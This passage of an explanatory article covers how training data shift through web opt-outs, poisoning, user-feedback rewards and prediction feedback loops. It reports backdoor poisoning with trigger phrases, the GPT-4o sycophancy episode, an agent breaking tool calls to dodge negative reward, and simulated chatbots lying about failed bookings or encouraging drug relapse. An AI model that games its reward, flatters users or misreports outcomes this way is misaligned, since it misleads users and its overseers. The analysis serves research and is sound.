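| Czech | October 2026 | 3.82% opt out of AI training | Lawenda |
| German | October 2026 | 0.70% opt out of AI training | Lawenda |

The Czech figure is high mostly because of one company. Sometime between early August and mid-September 2026, the online-shop platform Shoptet began adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search engines but disallows AI training, unless the shop owner changes the setting. This default accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs that Lawenda found. Without it, the Czech rate would be 0.84%. A developer who honours the line would have lost access to thousands of shops within weeks, without any action needed from the owners.

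Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, has taken a similar step. In August 2026 it announced that it would write customers' robots.txt files from their account settings and periodically refresh the list of barred crawlers (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). Domains that carry advertising refuse AI training by default. In September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced controls that let site owners refuse training and still appear in search results. The controls are based on a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

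Developers who track withdrawals through Common Crawl will undercount them, because sites that bar its crawler rarely enter its archive. Lawenda compared the Slovak sites in Common Crawl with a random sample from the national registry. The opt-out rate was 2.94% among the Common Crawl sites and 4.30% in the registry sample.

Whether a restricted page stays out of a training set also depends on the developer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt files. But *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger protocol, cites Cloudflare's August 2025 finding that the AI search company Perplexity had used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that barred its declared one. Common Crawl applies a restriction only from the time it appears, so older copies of the pages remain available. *Apertus* (2025)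 reports that the developers of a family of Swiss open models removed those copies too, and lost more English text than text in other languages. If a developer adopted that policy between two versions of a model, the training data would change even if no website had changed.

### What takes the place of withdrawn text

The mix of pages in a collection changes when some kinds of sites withdraw a larger share of their pages than others. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 pages from reputable news sites and 500 from misinformation sites, and their owners withdraw them at the rates in the table. That leaves 400 reputable pages and about 455 misinformation pages, so the reputable share falls from two-thirds to less than half. In the selection formula, s_t has dropped much further for reputable sites than for misinformation sites.

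Real collections have shifted less than that. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English extract of Common Crawl. Outlets with high ratings for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025, while the share from "hyperpartisan" domains rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They don't claim that crawler restrictions caused either change. The label "hyperpartisan" needs some care because it is based on whether mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans shared a site's links on Twitter. The word pairs that distinguish the left-leaning group include "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", which sound more like university pages than propaganda. FineWeb improved by another measure, as the share of text that a scoring model rated as educational grew from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

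Licensing deals can also make one developer's data differ from another's. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but explicitly barred others. The researchers attribute the difference to licensing deals. A robots.txt file doesn't show how much licensed text a developer used or what it replaced, so the effect on any model's answers is unknown.

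Suppliers can also change the mix by cleaning the data differently. Suppose a safety warning appears word for word on 50 sites, and a rumour contradicting it appears in 50 posts, each worded differently. If the supplier starts removing exact duplicates, the warning drops from 50 copies to one, while all 50 rumour posts remain. Cleaning can also affect fairness. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research in which filters for "undesirable" content disproportionately removed text from and about minorities.

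### What withdrawal does to a model

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested the effect on models directly. They took FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, and removed every document from sites that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the text by 8%, in line with Longpre and colleagues' forecast for a different collection. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the filtered one. Each had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the models differed in the mix of text but not the amount.

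Averaged over ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything scored 42.5% and the one trained on filtered data scored 42.8%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers made almost no difference (42.6%). Fan and colleagues think smaller publishers and republished articles made up for the loss.

The filtered model did worse with facts from tables and lists, and with claims altered to mislead. Filtering also reduced medical knowledge. In a separate experiment with far more training text, a model that received text from the restricted medical sites late in training scored 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, against 61.4% without it, and 46.9% on health and science claims, against 44.5%. The gain on biomedical questions did not appear with less training text.

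These tests measure knowledge, so they can't show whether a model becomes more partisan, less honest or less fair to some groups when reputable sources withdraw. The studies of robots.txt files did not examine models. Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger models would lose more. Restrictions have also spread since January 2025.

### Tay

People who stay on the web can also change the data on purpose. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, but withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

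Tay is weaker evidence of learned behaviour than its fame suggests. Many of the worst posts appeared because users typed "repeat after me" and Tay copied what followed, which did not require it to learn anything. Other posts were not direct copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". That reply could have come from other users' messages or from the public text that Microsoft used to build Tay. Microsoft's public statement did not explain how Tay used its conversations, so outsiders cannot tell which.

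### How much poison a model needs

Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for deliberate tampering with training data. An attacker can do this without breaking into the developer's computers. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) covers attackers who can reach only the raw data a company gathers, or only what its sensors observe, such as an object in front of a camera. Frequent retraining on fresh data keeps a model current, but it also gives these attackers repeated chances to poison it.

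Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

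The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The team measured the result by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

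A simple count suggests why extra clean text gave so little protection. Suppose k poisoned documents and m ordinary ones contain the trigger. Among the examples from which the model can learn what follows the trigger, the poisoned share is

k / (k + m)

If the phrase never occurs in ordinary text, m is zero and the share is 100%, whether the collection holds a million documents or a billion. The result was different for the support assistant's "escalate" labels because ten weeks of old labels on the same kind of message outweighed the new ones. The count does not explain why 250 documents were enough and 100 were not.

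Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, so that the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

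The study does not show that 250 documents could corrupt a commercial chatbot. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more examples. The team did not test whether the effect of poisoned web text survives the further training that developers normally use to make a model helpful and safe. They also placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's crawlers and filters.

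### Why tampering is harder to detect than accidental drift

Accidental drift tends to affect many records at once. When the Boston hospital changed its record system, whole columns went empty. Poisoning can affect far too few records to show up in summaries of the data. If a collection of 260 million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, someone who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of them.

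Testing the finished model may not help much either. An ordinary test won't contain the trigger, so a poisoned model can pass it. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poisoned and clean models performed similarly on standard benchmarks.

Attackers can also adapt to the checks. A broken sensor keeps producing the same bad readings after an engineer installs a filter, but a person who guesses how the filter works can write documents that look ordinary enough to pass it. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the defender can examine the data and the model afterwards.

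### Defences and their gaps

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the pipeline collected it and how the pipeline changed it. If a source later proves untrustworthy, the team can find its documents, remove them and retrain. But the record can't show that a document is trustworthy, and even a reputable site can carry tampered text without its operators knowing. Copying also obscures where text came from. Fan and colleagues still found New York Times passages in their filtered collection, many of them on sites that had republished the articles.

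Records also often stop at the boundary between organisations. Cesarano and Monperrus cite LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion samples in which the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material. Developers had already used the collection to build image generators, and nobody could list all of those generators.

Another defence is to limit how much any one website, account or supplier can contribute. This works against someone who floods the data from a single place. But a percentage limit does little against a small attack, because 0.1% of 260 million documents is 260,000, about a thousand times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. A limit on the number of documents per source can be much tighter, but an attacker can spread malicious documents over many sources. A developer can instead accept only approved sources, but then loses small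 sites and less common viewpoints, which skews the data in another way.

Developers can also hold new data back for some weeks before training on them. In that time, editors may repair a vandalised encyclopedia page, or a company may discover that a group of accounts is fake. The delay doesn't help against tampering that nobody notices, and a patient attacker can wait it out. It also slows the model's response to real changes. If developers hold a fraud filter's training data back for two months, the filter may miss a new kind of fraud for at least that long.

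If poison gets through anyway, further training on clean data may weaken its effect. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, the behaviour faded slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, at a rate that varied with how the team had mixed in the poison. A system that keeps retraining might benefit from this if the newer data do not contain more of the same poison.

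## User feedback as a training signal

Ordinary users can change a model without meaning to if its developer trains it on their reactions, whereas a poisoner writes documents in order to change it. Few users leave ratings, so developers often derive the reward signal from other user behavior.

Code completion is the simplest case. The editor suggests the next few lines, and the programmer can press Tab to accept them. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide from a reinforcement learning software project, counts Tab as acceptance and counts the suggestion as rejected if the user edits something else or lets 10 seconds pass. A programmer who stops to answer the phone is therefore counted as rejecting the suggestion. Extending the limit to 30 seconds would turn some slow readers' rejections into acceptances, even though nobody had changed how they work.

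Follow-up messages can be hard to interpret as feedback. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that scores a reply by the words in the user's next message. "Incorrect" and "redo" count as −1, while "thanks" and "continue" count for up to +1. If a user wrote "thanks anyway" and gave up, the reply would probably get a positive score. The system uses the scores to update a profile of each user and does not change the model's parameters, but a developer could use the same scores in reinforcement learning.

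People cannot react to every trial output that a model produces in training. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that predicts the reaction, and let it do the scoring. They also tend to combine several scores. If r_i(y) is the score that signal i gives to output y, and w_i is the weight of that signal, the total reward is

R(y) = w_1 · r_1(y) + w_2 · r_2(y) + …

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an AI system for its opinion on a weak business plan. One training signal scores the response's accuracy, and another predicts how the user will rate it.

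| Reply | Accuracy | Predicted rating | Total with ratings at 20% | Total with ratings at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once the weight on ratings exceeds one third. The replies and the user's opinion of them are the same in both columns. A developer can also reverse the ranking without changing the weights, by recording a new kind of reaction or discarding an old one.

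### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

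OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This one included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

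Before release, offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, were generally favourable. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of reaction that training had just begun to reward, so a flattering model was likely to pass.

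Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The release process also had no evaluation for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. The company weighed the favourable numbers against the testers' unease and launched the update.

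The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The edit quickly reduced much of the harm. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday, while paying subscribers were still waiting.

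How much the ratings contributed is unknown. OpenAI first said, as quoted by MacRumors, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account a few days later, it called its explanation an early assessment and said that each of the combined changes may have played a part. Memory, for instance, makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly. The account describes no test in which OpenAI removed the ratings and kept everything else.

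The April update cannot have caused all of the trouble, because some of it started earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling emails in March. The senders thought they were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had.

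### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has published a comparison of the kind that OpenAI's account lacks. Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a reply to add a heart, called a Love reaction, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, varying only the weight on that prediction and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned real users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

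| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions | reference | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | reference | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because users often add a heart as they leave, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. A heart therefore partly reflects where a reply came in the conversation, and the model learned to say goodbye. When one user greeted the assistant, it answered that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the reference version. Their replies became more cheerful but barely changed in length.

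The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to proper refusals because people seldom give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering the training data reduced the refusal problem only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety score to counteract it.

The gain in hearts is small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain of 9.7% is also uncertain, with a reported margin from under 1% to nearly 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many. The helpfulness figures come from a reward model, not users. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the GPT-4o case that rewarding users' reactions changes a model's behaviour, because assignment was random and only one weight was changed.

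A second team at Meta decided against using such signals directly as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several reactions, including whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within 10 minutes. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the predictions favoured wordy answers over questions. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Romantic role-play and image requests drew different ratios of positive to negative reactions, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type of conversation, regardless of the quality of the reply.

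Nie and colleagues kept the predictions only as an extra score for choosing training examples, partly because the twelfth version of the model failed. On user traffic, the reward model scored that version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a win rate well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, the win rate was only 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting errors in the reward. Most of the reward in this system came from trained annotators' preferences, so models can over-optimise signals other than user ratings.

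### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, first trained on users' live reactions with Tab, its completion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. A completion tool should not show suggestions that are likely to be wrong. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to ignore.

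An agent is different, because the user has asked it to do a job. In 2026 Cursor applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns the users' responses into rewards. Cursor then updates the model's parameters, tests the result and releases it if no significant regression appears. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed also helps the training, because the data come from almost the same model that is being updated.

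In A/B tests, the number of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the reward measures, so they are a weaker check than they seem.

The post gives more detail about two failures. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to do things like read a file or run a program. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded examples with invalid calls, which looks like ordinary data cleaning. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

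Invented numbers show why this paid. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success on a hard task. On average, trying is worth

0.3 × (+1) + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

while a discarded call is worth 0. Breaking the call pays better here, and on any other task where the chance of success is below one half. Cursor's repair was to keep the broken calls and count them as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, trying is again the better option, because −0.4 is higher than −1.

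This is a simplification, because discarding an example is not quite the same as giving it a reward of 0. Training does not directly change the probability of a discarded call. The broken call still becomes more likely, because training makes failed attempts less likely and the probabilities of all the options must add up to one. Many algorithms also subtract an average from each reward. If Cursor's algorithm compared each attempt only with other attempts at the same task, the average reward after subtraction would be zero, and breaking the call would no longer have an advantage. The post does not give the real rewards. It describes the broken calls as deliberate, but the arithmetic does not require the model to intend anything.

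Discarding examples can also hide the damage. Suppose a batch has 100 hard tasks and 100 easy ones, and the model completes 90% of the easy ones. If it tries everything, it completes 120 tasks and its average reward is 0.2. If it breaks the call on every hard task, those examples are discarded and it completes only 90 tasks, but the average reward over the remaining examples rises to 0.8. The model's own behaviour now determines s_t in the selection formula, and its failures on the hard tasks are missing from the data.

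In the second failure, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it did not write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize them when the request was clear, and the editing rate fell. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward. At Meta, users tended not to rate clarifying questions, which created a bias toward asking too few. Whether an assistant asks too much or too little can therefore depend on which user reactions its developer records.

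### Experiments with simulated and real users

Researchers can observe what happened under one company's reward in a live product, but they cannot ethically let a real chatbot learn to harm people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small open model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers retrained the model on the rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

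In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

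Few real users would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users exploitable. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them and behaved properly with everyone else. To see how so small a group can matter, suppose exploitable users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Honest advice for everyone averages 0.96 and encouragement for everyone averages −0.96, while giving each group what it rewards averages 1.0. The gain over honesty is only 0.04, but reinforcement learning can still teach the model this strategy if the conversation reveals which kind of user is present. In the main experiment, the user's description hinted that they were gullible, but the effect persisted without such an explicit clue.

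The usual defences did not work reliably. When the team mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, scores on general safety tests improved but harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Standard sycophancy tests often failed to detect any change, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original.

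Real people do reward some of this behaviour, though in a much milder form. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbots in 2023. Two years later, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, compared four versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the original model's first reply in 22.0% of trials, the reply from a version trained on everyone's ratings in 28.5%, and the reply from a personalised version in 31.8%. The remaining choices went to a version that received a description of the user but no extra training.

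The two versions trained on ratings also scored higher than the others on sycophancy, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and on acting like a friend, by 0.63 points, according to an AI grader. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a user rating 2.3 points higher out of 100. Each extra point of specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content, was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher. Training on the ratings increased specificity too.

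Kirk and colleagues also had a language model play each participant, which gives some idea of how far to trust simulated users. The simulated participants ranked the four versions in the same order as the real ones and liked sycophancy about as much. But they picked the same favourite as the person they imitated in only 32.3% of trials, against 25% for guessing. This makes the general incentive in Williams and colleagues' simulations plausible, but we cannot tell from their results how often real users would provoke the extreme behaviour.

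Feedback that praises good behaviour can accompany a decline in safety too. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained a model on 20 harmful requests that it initially refused. In each round, a simulated user responded approvingly, for instance by thanking the model for a clear refusal. Training then moved the model towards the answers it would give if it had seen that comment beforehand. Its compliance rate on a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The researchers reported the stage of training with the highest scores, so these are peak figures. The praise may not be the cause, because the unrelated sentence "I like Owls" had a similar effect. The content of the added text does matter, however, since an instruction not to help did not raise compliance.

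Other evidence suggests that user preferences get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, in which models learn from preferences between answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models learned from published datasets rather than live ratings of their own replies, so the results do not contradict Meta's test. But they show that a model can become sycophantic without user ratings, which is another reason for caution about the GPT-4o update.

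### Whether users expose bad behaviour

Training on users' reactions has benefits. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a study of learning from ordinary conversations, found clear improvements over strong alternatives, including on reasoning tasks. Jackson and colleagues argue for another benefit. They accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to game its reward, but they think real users make gaming harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas programmers who need working code will object, and each objection is in effect a bug report.

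Cursor's published accounts only partly support this. The company found the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, and its post does not mention users reporting either failure. Developers can also sometimes detect cheating in a simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions, during which the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. The team noticed these habits and sometimes added rewards to correct them.

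Users can penalise a fault only if they discover it before they react. Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. By then a programmer will often know whether the code runs, but perhaps not whether it has a security hole. The traveller with the imaginary booking would give a thumbs-up at once and discover only at the airport that the booking didn't exist. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours between messages, so users would judge a finished task instead of a single edit. That should make some faults easier to see, but it would also change what the reward measures.

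Flattery is a harder problem because users can see it and like it. Jackson and colleagues' argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, but a thumbs-up records only what they liked at that moment. Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic update. When the company later announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said that only 0.1% of its daily users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o, so the protest shows that some people value an agreeable model but doesn't show how common that preference is.

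People who dislike flattery may also drop out of the data. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery, stopped conversing with the chatbot and kept it only for practical tasks. Without their thumbs-downs, the average rating can rise even if nobody likes the flattery more than before.

Users helped expose the problems with the GPT-4o update, but much of their criticism came as complaints and mockery on social media, which a thumbs-up count does not include. OpenAI took two days after the full release to conclude that the model was misbehaving. A company working at Cursor's fastest pace could have released nine new versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before.

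## When a system's own outputs shape its next training data

A model's outputs can shape its later training data even when nobody rates those outputs. A system's decisions can determine which outcomes get recorded, and text a model writes can end up in later training data.

### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose its model estimates the default rate of each type of applicant from the lender's own records, and the lender refuses any type whose estimated rate is above 15%. Self-employed and salaried applicants both default 10% of the time. The lender starts with 20 loans to each type, and by bad luck 4 of the self-employed borrowers default. The model then estimates their default rate at 20%, and the lender stops lending to them. Since the lender gathers no new records on them, the estimate stays at 20% however often it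 retrains the model. The chance of four or more defaults in 20 such loans is about 13%, so a lender that sorts applicants into many types will probably make this mistake with some of them.

An error in the other direction corrects itself. If only one of the 20 salaried borrowers defaults, the lender estimates a default rate of 5% and keeps lending, and the new loans raise the estimate towards 10%. Most of the lasting mistakes are therefore unjustified refusals.

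In the selection formula, s_t has fallen to zero for self-employed applicants, so reweighting the records cannot help. The lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, accepting some extra defaults in order to learn which of them repay. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that employers have the same problem, because they see the job performance only of people they hired. Likewise, programs that predict reoffending are trained only on data from prisoners who were released.

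### Police patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to direct patrols. Some of those records come from residents' calls. Others come from incidents that officers discover on patrol, so they depend on where the software sent the officers.

In a simple example, two districts have equal crime, but the records show 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. The software always sends the patrol to the district with more records, so residents of the first district experience all of the police stops. One patrol in ten finds an incident, which brings the records to 70 and 40 after 100 patrols, and to 160 and 40 after 1,000. Every entry is accurate, but the first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%.

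Ensign and colleagues analysed a less extreme version, in which the software picks a district at random with probability proportional to its number of recorded incidents. They represent the records as an urn containing a red ball for each incident in district A and a black ball for each incident in district B. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an incident, which happens with probability λ_A in district A and λ_B in district B, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

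When the two districts have equal rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting counts. With 60 red balls and 40 others at the start, the final share averages 60% and usually lies between 50% and 70%. Collecting more data therefore never shows that the two rates are equal.

The result is worse when the rates differ even slightly. If officers find an incident on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the software eventually sends every patrol to B. When A and B have equal numbers of balls, B gains 11 of every 21 new ones. B then gets slightly more than half of the patrols and a larger share of the next balls, and the cycle repeats until A's share approaches zero. Under the paper's standard of fairness, patrols should be proportional to crime, so A would get 48% and B would get 52%.

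Calls from residents limit the error because they come from both districts regardless of where the patrol goes. If the software gives calls and discoveries equal weight, District A's share under the paper's formula is 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. The error grows as the districts become less alike, which is when police have the most reason to want predictions.

The proposed correction throws away some of the discovered incidents. If the software sends 90% of patrols to A, it ignores 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. Let p be the chance that the patrol goes to A. The chances of adding a ball are then

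A: p · λ_A · (1 − p)  B: (1 − p) · λ_B · p

and the factor p(1 − p) is the same in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true rates. Like inverse weighting, the correction requires known selection chances, which the software has because it sets them itself. It also needs some randomness. If patrols always go to the district with more records, p is 1 and the rule discards everything.

Ensign and colleagues tried this in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, using data from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac. One district had 609 recorded incidents and another had only 7, although survey-based estimates put daily drug use in the first at just 1.6 times that in the second. In the urn model without calls from residents, all patrols ended up in the first district. The correction brought that district's share of patrols close to the 61% that the estimates implied. The team also simulated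 PredPol, a commercial system, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the correction, its predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right rates. With the correction, they still fluctuated considerably, but around the right rates.

These are simulations, so they do not show how far any real city's patrols have drifted. They also assume that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and they warn that their correction might fail as a result.

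### When predictions change the outcome

In the lending and policing examples, the system changes the records but not the applicants or the crimes. Predictions can also change the outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank's model predicts that a customer may default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. This is world drift caused by the model.

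Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise when the bank uses that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on case Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)} [ ℓ(Z; θ) ]

Ordinary retraining does not minimise this quantity. It takes the data that the current model produced and finds the parameters that fit them best. A model is at a stable point, θ_PS, if retraining on its own data returns the same model:

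θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z ~ D(θ_PS)} [ ℓ(Z; θ) ]

Suppose a group of similar customers would default 6% of the time at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their rate enough to add 0.4 points to the true risk. If a model predicts 6%, 8.4% of them will default. If it is retrained to predict 8.4%, 9.36% will default, and further rounds bring the prediction to 10%, where it matches the true rate (6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10). A team that compares predictions with outcomes will then find no error, even though four of every ten defaults occur only because of the prediction.

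A stable model may not have the lowest average squared error. At the stable point, that error is 0.09. A model that predicted no risk would bring defaults back to 6% and have an error of 0.06. Retraining cannot settle on that model, because its data would show defaults at 6% and pull the prediction up again. The model with the lowest performative risk also isn't always good for the people it scores. In a biased-coin example by Perdomo and colleagues, that model overstates the bias, which makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

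Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped) and the data change only slightly when the model does. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, stable models are also close to the best ones, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys this research and lists methods that make retraining more gradual, including one designed to protect under-represented groups as the model settles.

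### OpenAI's goblins

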